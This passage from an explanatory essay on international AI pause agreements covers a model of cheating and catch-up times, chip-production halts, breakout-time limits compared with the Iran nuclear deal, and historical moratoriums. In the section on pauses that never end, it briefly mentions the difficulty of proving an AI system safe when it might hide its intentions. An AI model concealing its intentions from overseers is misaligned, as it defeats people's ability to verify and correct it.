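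Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that overtaking a paused leader would determine the outcome. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead in some other way, for example in a war.

### The clock without new chips

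Gan does not calculate what would happen if chip production stopped as well, but an estimate follows from the catch-up formula. Without growth in compute, the follower's own research would run at a roughly constant speed. With Gan's inputs, catching up would then take about 15 months whenever the follower started. That is more than twice the 6.89 months that inspectors need, so they would have enough time however long the agreement had lasted. This is an inference from Gan's equations, and it depends on the same assumptions as the original dates.

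Compute would keep growing after a chip halt began, because chips already in the pipeline would still arrive. A cheater could also move chips from serving customers to research. If the follower's research compute doubled for either reason, the follower would need 12 to 13 months to catch up. If it quadrupled, the follower would need about ten. Inspectors would still have enough time in both cases.

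A chip halt would help less if the two countries were nearly equal. A follower that had as much compute as the leader and didn't need to learn from the leader would catch up in about five months even if nobody got new chips. That is too fast for an agreement to last at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could last about five months with chip production running and indefinitely with production halted.

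A chip halt would protect an agreement for less time if research methods kept improving. Suppose researchers elsewhere kept publishing methods that made compute for research go three times as far each year. For the follower, this would be much like tripling its chips each year. By the same equations, the agreement would then run out of time at about month 25, only half a year later than with growing chip stocks and no new methods. A chip halt therefore needs a research ban to protect a long agreement, and the two countries would also have to keep their existing methods secret. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, almost as much as stopping chip growth does.

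None of this applies to a chip halt without a training cap. The clock measures how long a rival would need to overtake a frozen frontier, but under a chip halt alone both countries would keep training more capable models.

Governments could gain time in other ways. Gan suggests that the two countries commit to the same amount of safety research and check each other's work. This would make cooperation safer and more valuable for both, and move the last possible date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. To deter cheating, *Plan A* would let each country destroy the other's new data centres.

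### Limits based on breakout time

Arms controllers already set limits based on how long cheating would take. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could react if it broke the deal. A September 2026 proposal would do the same for AI. Under its limits, a skilled and well-funded team starting from permitted models and chips would need at least two to three years to build a gravely dangerous AI, such as one that improves itself without human help or one that enables attacks with biological weapons.

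The target is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. Enriching the second half of the uranium for a bomb takes about as much work as the first, but each improvement in AI can speed up the next. The proposal is meant to leave at least one year even if experts estimate three and are badly wrong.

Governments could reach the target by adjusting two limits. They could allow a stronger model if each developer had fewer chips, or more chips if the best permitted model was weaker. If somebody leaked a better training method, governments would have to tighten one of the limits. If chip production continued under a training cap, they would also have to keep tightening one of them to stay on target. A chip halt would remove that second reason for tightening.

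Today's best models may already be too close to danger to leave a two-year margin. The proposal estimates that AI could improve itself without human help within one to two years, and suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. That would set developers back only six to eight months, because they could start again from the best models that anyone can download. Also, as Barnett describes, nobody can yet prove that all copies of a model are gone.

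The Iran deal broke down after the United States withdrew in 2018 for political reasons that had little to do with the deal's measure of breakout. A long breakout time gives governments a chance to respond, but it doesn't make them stay in an agreement.

### Pauses that nobody ends

Some critics worry more that a pause would never end. They point out that nobody knows how to prove a new AI system safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. If governments demanded proof before lifting a pause, they might wait for decades.

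A training cap could make a pause harder to end, because everybody would see unused chips piling up and know that capabilities might jump when the cap ended. A cautious government would then extend the cap, and a year later the jump would be bigger and the case for another extension stronger. People who feared for their jobs might also campaign to keep the cap. One critic estimates a 10% to 50% chance that society will delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end.

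Some past moratoriums ended within a few years, while others were followed by lasting bans. Biologists soon ended their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and worked under safety guidelines instead. The American pause on funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous lasted from 2014 to 2017. But Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. The Soviet Union broke the 1958 nuclear test moratorium by resuming testing in 1961, but two years later a treaty permanently banned tests above ground.

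These examples suggest that a pause is easier to end when people have agreed on rules for what comes next. An AI pause with no test for when it should end would be closer to the German case. The examples don't show that pauses usually become permanent.

Critics also argue that an indefinite pause would need something like a global police state, because governments would have to watch ordinary researchers and small computers more closely as dangerous AI became cheaper to train. They add that any country that left the pause could become very rich. Others reply that people would give up the pause long before they accepted such surveillance, and that a pause of a few years could bring most of the benefits. Some supporters want permanent rules against dangerous AI, with exceptions for systems that developers can show are safe. They think a ban would still serve its purpose until developers could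 show this. Patients waiting for a treatment that better AI might have found would still be harmed by the delay.

The argument about a growing jump applies much less to a chip halt, because developers would already be using the chips they had. A chip halt might last too long for other reasons. Companies with large stocks of chips could charge more for them and would face fewer new competitors, so some would probably lobby to keep the halt. The chipmakers opposing them would have less money and fewer employees every year. Developers with idle chips would have a strong reason to lobby for an end to a training cap. Barnett expects AI companies to resist restraint in general and to gain political influence as they grow.

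Chip production could also stay down after a halt was lifted, if closed factories had lost their engineers and suppliers. The halt's effect on AI might fade much sooner, because developers could do more with the same chips as methods improved. The halt could then do great harm to the chip industry while barely slowing capabilities.

A fixed end date would help with both persistence and breakout. In Gan's model, a follower gains nothing by cheating if the leader will restart before it can catch up. A pause of just under 12 months is therefore safe from overtaking even without inspections, as long as both sides believe the end date. If governments renewed the pause for a second year with chip production still running, the follower would need only 8.61 months from the start of that year to catch up, so the end date alone would no longer prevent overtaking. If chip production had stopped too,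 the follower would still need about 15 months, and the two countries could renew the pause one year at a time.
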